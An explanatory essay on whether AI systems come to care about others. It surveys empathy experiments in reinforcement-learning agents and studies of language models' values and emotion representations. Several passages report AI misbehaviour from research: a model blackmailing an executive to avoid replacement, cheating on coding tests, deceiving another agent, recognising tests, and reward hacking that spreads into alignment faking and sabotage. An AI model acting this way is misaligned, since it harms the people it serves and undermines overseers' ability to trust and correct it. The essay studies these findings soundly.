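Railton, however, draws a hopeful conclusion from this. A child who can represent other people's wants as belonging to them has acquired something ethics requires, and she did so in order to predict them. This is part of his case that moral learning and other learning have a common root. His argument doesn't require a machine to feel anything. He thinks an artificial system could simulate others without reliving their experiences, provided it gave their goals "intrinsic weight" when choosing what to do.

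That weight is the coupling whose origin we are trying to explain. Railton's account of how children acquire it starts with how much they need other people. A baby who trusted no one without proof that they were reliable would never learn enough to get that proof. So children begin by trusting and cooperating, and become more selective with experience. In their second year, they will try to help a stranger struggling with a task, without being promised a reward. By three or four, they resist rules from adults that seem harmful or unfair. According to Railton, a two-year-old solves problems alone about as well as a chimpanzee of the same age, and humans pull ahead because they learn and work together.

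Railton also cites research suggesting that psychopaths have trouble paying attention, controlling their impulses and foreseeing bad outcomes, including for themselves. Damage to moral learning might therefore come with damage to other kinds of learning. But any such damage hardly shows in IQ scores, which are only very weakly related to psychopathy. Railton accepts that manipulative people can be quite intelligent and do well for a long time, but he replies that exploiting a community of people who share knowledge is easier than building and sustaining one.

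This seems true of humans, who can't learn much alone. A machine can copy itself, and it can learn from what people have already written whether or not it treats them well. It may still gain from working with others, but it could cooperate just for those gains. As Dung notes, Railton describes what might happen by default and doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral. Railton's example is a community of self-driving cars, which would learn to drive safely much faster if they pooled their data. The cars could share everything they learned and still give a pedestrian's pain only the weight their designers had put into the definition of safe driving.

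## What had to be built into artificial agents before they helped?

Designers can build concern for others into an agent and test its effect, whether or not such concern ever arises from learning alone. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, did this with simple simulated agents that had to keep up their energy. The agents didn't share food when they could only see that a partner was hungry, but they did when the partner's hunger was added to their own.

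### Two agents and one supply of food

The first experiment imitates capuchin monkeys sharing food through a mesh. One simulated agent, the possessor, has food. The other, the partner, has none and can't do anything to get it. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At every step the possessor can eat, which sets its own energy to High, or pass food, which sets the partner's to High. An agent that is High and gets no food has a 10% chance of falling to Low, where it stays until it is fed. The simulation ends if either agent is Low for ten steps in a row, so a long run means both are doing well.

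The possessor learns by trial and error, and its reward depends on homeostasis, the regulation of a body's internal state within the limits that keep it alive. Its drive measures how far the possessor is from the state it should be in. The drive is 0.051 when the possessor's energy is High and 2.996 when its energy is Low. The possessor earns reward when the drive falls and loses reward when the drive rises.

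Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the possessor:

| Condition | Sees the partner's energy | Partner's drive counts in its own |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive | Yes | No |
| Affective | No | Yes |
| Full | Yes | Yes |

In the affective and full conditions, the possessor tries to reduce a combined drive:

*D* = *D*(possessor) + *w* × *D*(partner)

This is the same coupling as in the factory machine's formula, except that here lower numbers are better. Yoshida and Man set *w* at 0.5.

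Each version was trained 20 times, with runs of up to 2,000 steps. In the none condition, the possessor rarely passed food, and the runs got no longer with training. The cognitive possessor did no better, although it could see that its partner was starving. The affective and full possessors kept both agents alive for a long time. The affective possessor couldn't tell when its partner was hungry, so it passed food very often. The full possessor was more likely to pass food when its partner's energy was Low. Seeing the partner's energy improved the help only when the possessor already had a reason to help.

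A selfish possessor gains nothing by feeding its partner, because the partner can't retaliate or return a favour. The cognitive possessor is in much the same position as a paperclip maximiser that learns that the people in a town are in agony.

### How strong the coupling has to be

Yoshida and Man don't say how small *w* could be before the possessor stopped sharing, but we can work out a rough threshold from their numbers. Suppose the possessor is High and the partner is Low. If the possessor eats, it stays High and the partner stays Low, so the combined drive is 0.051 + 2.996*w*. If it passes the food, the partner becomes High, but the possessor has a 10% chance of falling to Low. Its own expected drive is then (0.9 × 0.051) + (0.1 × 2.996), or about 0.346, and the combined drive is 0.346 + 0.051*w*. Passing is better when

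0.346 + 0.051*w* < 0.051 + 2.996*w*

which is true when *w* is above 0.1. The threshold equals the 10% risk because the possessor is accepting a one-in-ten chance of the same loss that the partner has already suffered. At the experiment's *w* of 0.5, eating leaves a combined drive of 1.549 and passing leaves 0.371, so the possessor should pass. At a *w* of 0, eating leaves 0.051 and passing leaves 0.346, so it should eat.

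The same calculation gives a threshold of 1 if both agents are High or both are Low, and 10 if only the possessor is Low. So at 0.5, a possessor that looked one step ahead would share only when it was High and its partner was Low. This fits the more selective sharing in the full condition.

A possessor that looked further ahead would share at a much lower *w*. The threshold would fall to roughly 0.01, because one meal keeps the partner High for ten steps on average, while a possessor that falls to Low can eat at the next step. Better planning can therefore lead a possessor with only weak concern for others to share, but it can't make passing food worthwhile if *w* is 0.

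### Fetching food and rescuing a partner

In the second experiment, the possessor has to carry the food to its partner. It moves along a row of five positions, with the food at the right-hand end and the partner stuck at the left. Energy can now take any value, and the ideal is 0. Each agent loses 0.003 per step and gains 0.1 from a meal, and the run ends if either agent's energy goes below −1 or above 1. Again, the possessor learned to help only when its drive was coupled to the partner's. The affective possessor fed its partner at many different energy levels, probably because it couldn't see when its partner needed food.

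In the third experiment, both agents can move around a two-dimensional field, collect food and give it to each other. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move. At each step, an agent also has a 0.0005 probability of an accident, which drops its energy to −0.7 and immobilises it. An injured agent loses 0.001 energy per step, so its partner has about 300 steps to bring food before the injured agent's energy reaches −1 and the run ends. In one affective run, an agent fetched a food pellet for its immobile partner, which could then move again.

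Agents without coupling didn't learn to help here, even though a selfish agent might gain by keeping its partner alive, since it could later need rescuing itself. Perhaps accidents were too rare for them to discover this benefit, or neither agent had any reason to help first. A more capable learner might have learned to exchange help, but only because doing so was useful to it.

### Reading a partner's expression

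In these experiments the simulation gave the possessor its partner's exact energy level, or added the partner's true drive to the possessor's own. Animals have to infer others' states from faces and behaviour. Yoshida and Man therefore gave both agents the same fixed network, which turned an agent's energy level into five visible numbers that served as a crude facial expression. The possessor had access to its own energy level and expression, so it could train a decoder to infer energy from expression. It then applied this decoder to its partner's expression to estimate the partner's energy.

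This is fairly close to Sutskever's idea of modelling others with the circuit we use to model ourselves. The results below give the average number of steps for which both agents survived in the five-position task, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive (sees the decoded energy) | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
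| Full (sees the decoded energy) | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A partner that started at 0 and never ate would last about 333 steps, so the cognitive possessor seems to have barely helped it. The possessor read its partner with a decoder trained on itself, but this didn't motivate it to help. This doesn't refute Millidge, though. A learned reward model might respond to the partner's hunger as if it were the possessor's own, but a fixed rule calculated the possessor's reward and couldn't make that error.

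Training the decoder clearly helped in the full condition. In the affective condition the intervals overlap, so the benefit is less certain. An untrained decoder worked better than Yoshida and Man expected, but it had no such effect in the food-sharing task.

The decoder's task was also easy because both agents expressed hunger in exactly the same way. A factory machine that learned to recognise overheating from its own warning lights would have trouble recognising it from a person's scream.

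### What the designers supplied

Yoshida and Man wrote the partner's drive into the quantity that the agent was trying to reduce, so none of these agents discovered for itself that its partner's hunger mattered. In an earlier version of the work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) also concluded that agents need some motivation beyond their own homeostasis before they will help. The experiments show what such a coupling does once an agent has one, but not whether a capable agent would acquire one by itself.

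If anything, learning made the uncoupled possessor less helpful. Before training, it would choose more or less at random and so pass food about half the time. After training, it rarely passed food, because it had become better at reducing its own drive and sharing didn't help with that.

We have no reason to think these agents felt hungry, either. Their drives are numbers, so the experiments test only coupling, and we can't learn from them whether felt understanding would add to it.

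### Changing the signal

When the possessor has to decode its partner's expression, its drive depends on how hungry the partner *looks*. Suppose we added a third action to the food-sharing task, in which the possessor eats and puts a mask on its partner that makes it look High. With *w* at 0.5, the options for a High possessor with a Low partner would be:

| Action | Combined drive, using the partner's appearance | Combined drive, using its real energy |
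|---|---|---|
| Eat | 1.549 | 1.549 |
| Pass food | 0.371 | 0.371 |
| Eat and mask the partner | 0.077 | 1.549 |

If the agent with the food were coupled to its partner's appearance, it would mask that appearance and let the partner starve, whereas an agent coupled to the partner's real energy would pass the food.

Yoshida and Man's agents had no way to stop another's distress from affecting them except by helping. A capable optimiser in the real world would have many other ways, some of them easier than helping. It could keep suffering people out of sight, or retrain its own decoder to read distress as calm. People do something similar when they walk away from a victim whose pain upsets them.

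Coupling the agent to people's real states would prevent this, but an agent that aimed only to reduce suffering might painlessly kill someone who was suffering, because the dead feel no pain.

### Swapping places

An earlier design asks what an agent would want in someone else's position. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, started with a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. Their version, Empathic DQN, also imagines that the agent has swapped places with another creature and uses the agent's own estimates to judge how good that position would be. It then aims for a weighted average:

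β × value of its own position + (1 − β) × value of the other's position

They call β "selfishness". When β is 1, the agent ignores the other creature, and when it is 0.5, the agent gives both positions equal weight, as it would with a *w* of 1.

In the first test, a robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random. The robot earns a point for every step it keeps working, up to 500 steps. When the two collide, whichever is above or to the right harms the other. A harmed cat leaves the room, which makes the robot safe because the cat is the only danger. Over five runs at each setting, more selfish robots harmed the cat more often and survived more easily. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually found ways to survive without harming the cat.

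The second test has nine batteries, which a robot and a human can both collect. The first battery each of them collects is worth 1 point, the second 0.9, and so on. A robot that took all nine would earn 5.4 points, whereas a five–four split would earn the two of them a total of 7.4. Robots with a selfishness of 1 took many of the batteries, those at 0.5 shared most equally, and those at 0.25 ended up with fewer than the human.

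Empathic DQN can fail because the agent judges another's position by its own preferences. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may benefit from plugging itself into a wall, while a cat will not. A robot that nothing could damage would also register no harm in the cat's position, however badly the cat was hurt. The swap was hand-written code, which worked even when the cat was out of the robot's sight.

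*EMOTE*, a later paper by Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, deals with agents whose tastes differ. In their example, someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice can understand a liquorice lover's pleasure by imagining him eating chocolate. Their system similarly translates another agent's situation into one that the learner would respond to in the same way, and infers from this what the other agent wants. But to make the learner considerate, they again had to choose how much weight to give the other agents' rewards.

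Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, make the gap between modelling and caring especially clear. Their system uses what one agent has learned about acting to recognise other agents and infer their goals. Starting from an agent trained to collect food, the system learned to imitate a second agent with a different goal, and wasn't misled by a decoy that moved at random. They call this task "purely epistemic", meaning that it is only about knowledge. To act on the other agent's goals as well as its own, the system would need a further rule for combining them, which they leave for future work.

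In *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, Hewson (2024) proposes a similar swap for language models. A model would exchange the names in a conversation, estimate how rewarding its reply was for the other person, and train on that reward. Hewson reports no experiments, and acknowledges that the model would assume people want what it wants. It would also consider only the person it was talking to, so it might help a user hurt somebody else.

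### Treating Bob like oneself

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained language models to process text about themselves and text about others in similar ways, instead of adding someone else's welfare to the models' goals.

In their main test, the model plays a burglar who wants to steal an expensive object and knows which of two rooms holds it. A second burglar, Bob, wants it too and asks which room to try. The model deceives him if it recommends the room with the cheap object instead. For training, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts. In one prompt of each pair, the model intends to steal the object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob intends to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to him. The researchers compared the model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes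 text) on the two prompts and adjusted the network to make them more alike.

The table shows how often each model was deceptive. The last column is for a treasure hunt that the training prompts didn't cover.

| Model | Before training | After training | Treasure hunt, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 17.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 100% | 9.4% | 0% |
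| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 2.7% | 0% |

Asking the models to be honest made almost no difference. After the training, they could still usually say where Bob wrongly believed an object to be, so they hadn't lost the distinction between Bob and themselves. The training's effect is large, but it comes from short, artificial stories, and in the smallest model it hardly carried over to the treasure hunt.

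The tests measured deception, not suffering. Someone advising himself has no reason to lie, so a model that treats Bob more like itself will tell him the truth. Whether it would also spare him pain depends on how it treats its own pain. If a model has no aversion to being damaged, making "Bob is burned" resemble "I am burned" gives it no reason to protect Bob.

Too much overlap could make a model less useful to others: an assistant that treated "Bob is hungry" exactly like "I am hungry" might order lunch for itself. The model could also still deceive if there is too little overlap, since the training works on one layer of the network and the model might keep the distinction elsewhere. Kuhn and colleagues call the method "primarily intuition-driven" and note that it depends on correctly identifying which activations represent self and other.

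### Bodies that can fail

A machine may need something of its own to lose before it can share anyone else's distress. Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio made homeostasis central to their 2019 proposal for machines with feelings. In 2023, they joined Leonardo Christov-Moore and others in proposing a route to artificial empathy that would prevent antisocial robots. Yoshida and Man build on both proposals when they describe their agents as having vulnerable bodies, meaning that the worse an agent's condition becomes, the harder it is for the agent to repair it.

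The agents in the two-dimensional field are vulnerable in this way, because one that runs too low on energy can't go and get food. But without the coupling, vulnerability didn't make them help. A vulnerable body might support a machine's coupling by giving the machine bad states of its own to compare with ours.

Making a machine vulnerable could also make it more dangerous. A robot that needs electricity to survive has a reason to take it from a hospital, and a robot that avoids damage has a reason to stop people switching it off. A capable robot might remove its vulnerability by armouring itself or making copies of itself. And if the robot felt its bad states, designers who hoped to reduce suffering would have added to it.

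### Hinton's AI mothers

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton wants designers to build in a much stronger concern for people. In August 2025 he called for superintelligent AI with "maternal instincts", arguing that a mother and her baby are our only example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one (Fortune, 2025). "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. According to another Fortune article, he expects a superintelligence to want to survive and gain more control, so he doubts that people could keep it in check by force. He was still making the case for maternal instincts in early 2026 (TechCentral.ie, 2026).

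Hinton also thinks that most AI mothers wouldn't want to lose their maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die. This is an example of what Bostrom calls goal-content integrity, and here it would help us. But it would also preserve a badly designed version of the instinct, and by saying "most", Hinton allows that some AI mothers might give it up.

Real maternal care is only partly a good model for AI. A baby can get his mother out of bed at night but can't decide where the family lives, and people may want more say than that over their future. Mothers also tend to favour their own children, so an AI with this instinct might protect humans but ignore the suffering of other animals.

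Comparing a superintelligence to a mother doesn't tell an engineer what to build. Evolution gave mothers their instinct, and Hinton said he didn't know how to reproduce it in a machine, Entrepreneur reports. One difficulty would be specifying what the AI should respond to. A superintelligence designed only to stop people crying could sedate everyone, just as a mother who only wanted quiet could sedate her baby.

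## Do language models respond to others' distress, and would that survive greater capability?

Hinton wants AI to have an instinct to care, but he doesn't know how engineers could build one. Language models already respond to distress, although nobody gave them a formula that includes another person's welfare, as Yoshida and Man did for their agents. If a user writes that her dog died this morning and she doesn't know what to do with his things, a typical model will offer condolences before it suggests donating them to an animal shelter.

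A language model's training has two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word (or piece of a word) in a vast amount of mostly human writing, and the result is called a base model. In post-training, developers teach it to answer users as a particular character, usually a helpful assistant. A model's condolences might come from the human writing or from the assistant's character, or perhaps any sufficiently capable system would offer them. Which explanation is right affects what we should expect as models improve.

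### Recognising harm and condemning it

In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues tested how 17 models judge the treatment of animals. They used a language model to write 1,003 remarks by imaginary users, such as one who finds goose liver too delicious to care how it is made, and checked the remarks by hand. Each model judged whether each remark was speciesist, meaning that it discriminated by species, and separately whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models called 86% of them speciesist but only 34% morally wrong.

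This looks like the gap between knowing about harm and caring about it, but the second figure measures care only roughly. Many of the remarks are mild, and someone who sees nothing wrong with praising a leather jacket may still hate to see a pig in pain.

The models condemned 49% of the remarks about fur but 28% of those about meat, and 69% of those about rabbits but 27% of those about sheep. A sheep can presumably suffer about as much as a rabbit, so the models weren't judging by suffering alone. Their judgements about fur and meat match Western custom, as we would expect if they had learned them from Western writing.

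More capable models weren't consistently more critical of the remarks. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet condemned 30%, 19% and 21% of them, and Gemini's rate fell by about six percentage points with each version. DeepSeek's reasoning model condemned more of the remarks than its ordinary chat model, but was worse at recognising them as speciesist. Developers change many things between versions, so these figures can't isolate the effect of capability, but they are evidence against any strong tendency for concern about animals to rise with it.

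Jotautaitė and colleagues also gave seven models questions that psychologists had previously asked people. The models' stated attitudes were slightly less speciesist than people's, but when asked which of two sinking boats to save, the models were more likely than people to choose one human over several animals. They showed no preference for humans over animals with equal mental abilities, and tended to save an animal described as more mentally capable than the human. The researchers tentatively suggest that the models weigh mental capacity rather than species. If so, this is different from weighing suffering, because pain can be just as bad for an individual with less mental capacity.

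Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* scores the reasoning in models' answers on 13 criteria, such as whether an answer mentions large harms to animals when the user hasn't asked about them. GPT-4.1 scored 0.72 out of 1, Grok 4 Fast 0.704 and Claude Haiku 4.5 0.65. Another language model marks the answers, and some of its marks depend on a particular view of ethics. For example, it failed an answer that chose to save a wild boar over a farmed pig for ecological reasons, and one reader asked why that counted as prejudice.

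One of the developers told a reader that models can score nearly 100% if they see the marking scheme first, so a model that scores 0.65 without it can produce the other answers but doesn't do so unprompted. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* similarly notes that nearly any AI will say it cares about animals if asked, but this concern may not carry over into its advice.

### Choosing between lives

A model may also have priorities that it wouldn't state. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) looked for them by asking 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, using pairs from a list of 500 outcomes. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question with the options swapped, so a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent.

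They then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices. They gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a spread σ(*x*), because a model doesn't always answer the same way. The probability that it picks *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²))

where Φ turns the difference into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, for example, the model should pick the better outcome about 76% of the time.

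This fitted the choices of more capable models better. The largest models almost never had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Something like the V in our formula seems to become more definite as models grow, although nobody programmed it.

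The contents of this V are less reassuring. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The model may deny such preferences if someone asks directly.

These exchange rates need care. For each kind of good, such as lives in a given country, the researchers fitted a curve U(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*, where *N* is the number of lives. A small *a* means that the model hardly notices how many lives are at stake. Two invented cases, with every spread set at 1, show why this matters:

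| Sensitivity to numbers (*a*) | Advantage of one Japanese life over one American life | How often the model picks the Japanese life | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 95% | 10 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 63% | 10 to 1 |

The first model's choices strongly favour Japanese lives. The second model's choices lean only slightly that way, which might come from the wording of the question, but they depend so little on the number of lives that it takes ten Americans to balance the lean. Both are troubling responses to suffering, for different reasons. The forced choice also gave the models no way to answer that two people's lives matter equally.

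The models' utilities became more alike as capability increased. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. Someone who expects good reasoners to discover moral truths might see the convergence as support, but the models also preferred some nationalities over others, which doesn't look like a moral discovery. More capable models were also more averse to gaining power by force and to futures in which their own preferences had changed. The aversion to changed preferences resembles what Bostrom calls goal-content integrity, but it concerns only the models' stated choices and doesn't show that they would resist retraining.

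### Inside a model that reads about distress

In 2024, Geoff Keeling and colleagues had language models play a game for points in which some options came with a stated amount of pain. Several models gave up points once the stated pain was severe enough. But the pain was only a description in the instructions, and a model trained on human writing might avoid it because people in stories do. Researchers had to look inside a model to learn more.

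Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model developed by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They recorded the model's activations for each story, averaged them for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed patterns that appear in neutral text. This gave them an "emotion vector" for each emotion, a list of numbers characteristic of it. With the vector for "desperate", for example, they could measure how active that concept was at any point in a text, or strengthen it by adding the vector to the model's activations.

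The vectors respond to what a situation means as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user says he feels great because Tylenol (paracetamol) has taken away all his pain, and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector is more active if he has taken 8,000 mg, a life-threatening dose, than 1,000 mg. He is cheerful in both cases, so the vector seems to reflect the danger he is in rather than how he feels.

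To find out whose emotions the model represents, the researchers studied dialogues in which the two speakers felt differently. The model used one set of vectors for the emotions of whoever was speaking, whether the assistant or the user, and a second, nearly unrelated set for the other party's emotions. The first set also represented the speaker's emotions when the characters were called Person 1 and Person 2, so it isn't specific to the assistant.

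This partly fits Sutskever's suggestion, because the model uses the same representations for itself and others. But Sutskever suggests that people model others with a circuit they already use for themselves, whereas this model learned to represent other people in pretraining and only later used those representations to play the assistant. It may therefore have had no concern for itself to extend to others. The model also keeps the speaker's emotions separate from the other party's, as Byrnes would expect of any accurate predictor.

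### When distress becomes leverage

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers used a scenario in which the model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns that it will soon be replaced by another system, and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. In a related version, the "desperate" vector became much more active when the model processed Kyle's plea to a colleague to keep the affair secret. It was active again when the model worked out that it could use the affair to blackmail him.

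The next table shows how often the model blackmailed Kyle when the researchers strengthened or weakened a vector by a fixed amount. It also gives results for a programming task in which the model had to add up lists of numbers impossibly fast. The model could admit it had failed or cheat by writing code that passed the tests without properly solving the problem.

| Change to the model | Blackmailed Kyle | Cheated on the task |
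|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate" strengthened | 72% | 100% |
| "Desperate" weakened | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" strengthened | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" weakened | 66% | 100% |

The experiment shows that these representations help to cause the behaviour. It also shows that a model can represent a man's panic in some detail and, like the torturer in the hospital, use that information for its own purposes.

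Strengthening either the "happy" or the "sad" vector made blackmail less common, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant. Strengthening the kinder emotions also didn't always help the other person. In another test, a user believed her paintings predicted disasters, and the unaltered model politely explained how coincidences can mislead people. With the "loving" vector strengthened, it told her she had a profound gift.

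These results come from one company's model in artificial situations. The blackmail tests also used an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised too readily that it was being tested and never blackmailed anyone. The final version's good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it believed the situation was real.

### Why a representation need not be felt

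The model turns its activations into a probability for each possible next word, so adding the "desperate" vector can change behaviour by making words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely. Every word the model produces then affects the ones after it. The influence can also be less visible. With "desperate" strengthened, the model cheated on the programming task while its written reasoning stayed composed.

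None of these steps requires the model to feel desperate. In the same way, a wind speed recorded in an airline's computer can ground a plane even though there is no wind inside the computer. Sofroniew and colleagues call the model's states "functional emotions" because they affect its behaviour in some of the ways that emotions affect people's, but leave open whether the model experiences anything.

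The researchers did find some differences from human emotion. A man who gets terrible news will still be sad when he reads a cheerful sentence a minute later. The vectors instead track whichever emotion is most useful for predicting the next few words, and the researchers found no lasting state that belonged to the assistant. The model can look back at earlier text, so it may not need a lasting state to behave consistently. *How emotions affect LLMs*, a comment by Stanford's Luo Lab, calls it debatable whether such computations can teach us anything about those in brains.

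Pearce's claim is about minds that feel, so the experiment doesn't test it directly. If the model feels nothing, it is the kind of system he exempts. If it does feel something, a mind with feelings blackmailed a man soon after representing his panic, though Pearce could say that the model represented the panic badly.

### Where the concern comes from

Comparing a base model with its finished version is one way to separate the effects of human writing from those of later training. Sofroniew and colleagues did this with messages that were emotionally difficult for an assistant. In one, a user says she has stopped talking to most people because only the AI really listens to her. The "loving" and "empathetic" vectors were highly active in both versions. The base model began by saying how honoured it was by her trust, while the finished model told her directly that it was concerned.

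The researchers also had both versions choose between pairs of activities, such as putting data into tables or helping someone defraud elderly people. The two versions had very similar preferences, except that the finished model liked harmful activities less. Pretraining therefore seems to have produced most of the model's responses to emotion, and later training seems to have changed what the model did with them and made it more averse to causing harm.

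The comparison is imperfect because some of the base model's warmth may come from text about AI rather than from ordinary human writing. When the researchers asked it about being shut down, it described itself as an AI assistant that Anthropic had created to be helpful, harmless and honest, so it had evidently learned about such assistants before post-training began.

Another method is to add compassionate text to a model's training and see what changes. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the lowest score in Sentient Futures' comparison, at 0.555. Compassion in Machine Learning then trained it on about 3,000 artificial documents, and its score rose to 0.723, slightly above that of GPT-4.1, a much more capable model. However, the group helped to develop the benchmark, and the training may have taught the model to write the kind of answer that the benchmark rewards. The developers have since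 renamed the benchmark ANIMA, and *An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark ANIMA* examines whether higher scores on it correspond to lower risks for animals.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a similar method, in which a model is trained on additional documents after pretraining and before it learns to follow instructions. The 2,200 documents link compassion for sentient beings with being a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They describe respected institutions that consider animals' welfare as a normal part of making good decisions, and none contains an instruction to care about animals. The aim is for the model to treat compassion as part of being competent, not as a phrase to repeat. If this works, a model might associate capability with care because the two were linked in its training text, even if they have no deeper connection.

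Capability is the least likely source of the concern. A model has to be fairly capable to notice that a cheerful man has taken a dangerous dose, so capability makes some kinds of concern possible. But someone who wanted the man dead could use the same knowledge equally well.

### Imitation and the search for results

If language models are kind mainly because they imitate people, a system that relied less on imitation might not be kind. Steven Byrnes makes this argument about artificial superintelligence (ASI) in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026). He uses "ruthless sociopath" to mean a system that lies, cheats and steals whenever this serves its purposes, and doesn't care who lives or dies.

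Byrnes starts by asking how an AI could do something extremely difficult, such as running an innovative company for years. It couldn't succeed by acting at random, so something must explain how it finds the right actions. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. The AI may imitate what a skilled human would do, or it may want certain results and search for actions that bring them about. He calls the second "consequentialism". Moral philosophers use that word for the view that consequences make actions right or wrong, but Byrnes uses it only to describe how a system chooses. A consequentialist in his sense is close to what we have been calling an optimiser.

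Byrnes argues that language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitating people, and that they aren't ruthless because most of those people aren't. A system that searches hard for results has no such restraint. If its goal is to make someone happy, it may find that drugging them works best. If it is penalised for lying, it may learn only to avoid getting caught.

Byrnes then argues that imitation can't lead to superintelligence. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, with no outside information. People in a similar position started with stone tools and eventually invented writing, mathematics and industry. To match them, the models would have to keep learning from their own ideas. They would also need a way to select which ideas to keep, because otherwise small mistakes would build on one another. Byrnes thinks this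 selection would have to depend on results. He expects that as the models learned more from it, the influence of the original human writing would fade, along with the kindness they had learned from that writing.

Byrnes doesn't claim that today's language models are ruthless. He thinks they will most likely remain imitators, and another kind of AI will become superintelligent instead. The other possibility he sees is that someone will turn language models into systems that search powerfully for results. In both cases, he expects ruthless AI unless researchers invent a way to prevent it.

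Searching for results doesn't by itself make a system ruthless towards people. The hospital program that counted each night of pain as half an operation searched for the best result and still spared patients pain. The danger is in the goals that designers can specify, which may leave out something important or contain loopholes. Byrnes accepts that a relentless optimiser could in principle create a wonderful future. His claim is about what current methods will produce, so it is stronger than the orthogonality thesis, which is only that indifferent agents are possible.

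Several readers pointed out that humans also search for results, and most aren't sociopaths. Byrnes replies that evolution gave people social instincts, which shape how they learn throughout their lives, and that nobody yet knows how to give a machine an equivalent. He thinks empathy doesn't arise by default from learning to predict rewards, but that a solution probably exists, and he is looking for one.

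### Could later training preserve kindness?

One commenter suggested that a model could begin as an imitator, acquire roughly human goals, and keep them as it became better at achieving results. On this view, a kind model would become more effective at being kind as its abilities grew. People often learn this way. A nurse who learns to run a hospital becomes much better at getting what she wants, but she may still want patients to recover, and she will notice if her new methods meet their targets but leave patients worse off.

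Another commenter thought it more than 50% likely that developers could preserve a model's good character through further learning, but was less confident about superintelligence. The commenter suggested that developers could keep training the model's character while it learned everything else, and that the model could check whether new lessons fitted its existing values. Byrnes answered that a model that keeps learning without limit needs some independent measure of success, and would eventually serve only that measure.

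Continued character training might keep a steady share of a system's training data while the share of human writing shrinks. Suppose pretraining provides one unit of human writing, and each later round adds one unit of data that the system selects by results. After 99 rounds, human writing makes up only 1% of the total. If developers devote 5% of each new round to character training, that training's share of the total approaches 5% and stays there.

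The influence of character training needn't match its share of the total. If that training rewards honesty while the other 95% rewards successful deception, the system may learn to tell the two situations apart and behave differently in each. Five per cent might be enough if the rest of the training had nothing to do with honesty. So the proportion probably matters less than whether kindness and success conflict in the tasks the system learns from.

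Another objection to Byrnes is that ruthlessness may be a poor strategy. A commenter said that if he pretended to care about his friends while exploiting them, they would find out and he would lose them. A system that can't estimate its chance of getting caught may do better by always being honest, and training might turn honesty into a habit.

A more capable system could estimate the chance of being caught and cheat only when it was low enough, much as the paperclip maximiser caused agony once it could keep it secret. Byrnes argues more generally that a ruthless agent can imitate kindness when that works and drop it when it stops working. The commenter expected overseers to improve as well, since they could test an AI in many situations and inspect its internal workings. Byrnes doubts that this will be enough, because a capable AI may recognise a test, as the final version of Sonnet 4.5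 apparently did. He also warns that training an AI to pass inspections of its thoughts may teach it to hide them. Sofroniew and colleagues have a similar worry about training models not to show negative emotions, although they suggest using emotion vectors to monitor models for signs of desperation.

### What reinforcement learning has shown so far

Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to improve language models, for example by rewarding code that passes tests, so we can see what happens as models depend less on imitation. A commenter told Byrnes that older findings about the importance of pretraining may therefore be out of date. Byrnes cites three papers from 2025 that downplay how much ability this training adds. He also points out that reinforcement learning can use more computing power than pretraining without becoming the main influence on the model.

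Some of the results support his worry. Sofroniew and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to cheat on realistic programming tasks also began to behave badly elsewhere. The models pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious people and tried to sabotage the code for the research itself, although training had rewarded them only for passing tests. This is evidence that learning from results can damage a model's character well beyond the task it is learning.

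But it doesn't show that all learning from results does so. These models had learned to cheat, and a model rewarded only for honest solutions might learn something quite different. Sonnet 4.5 had also been through reinforcement learning, and its "angry" vector became active during training when it refused to help design features that would exploit children. It's unclear where that refusal came from, but reinforcement learning hadn't removed it.

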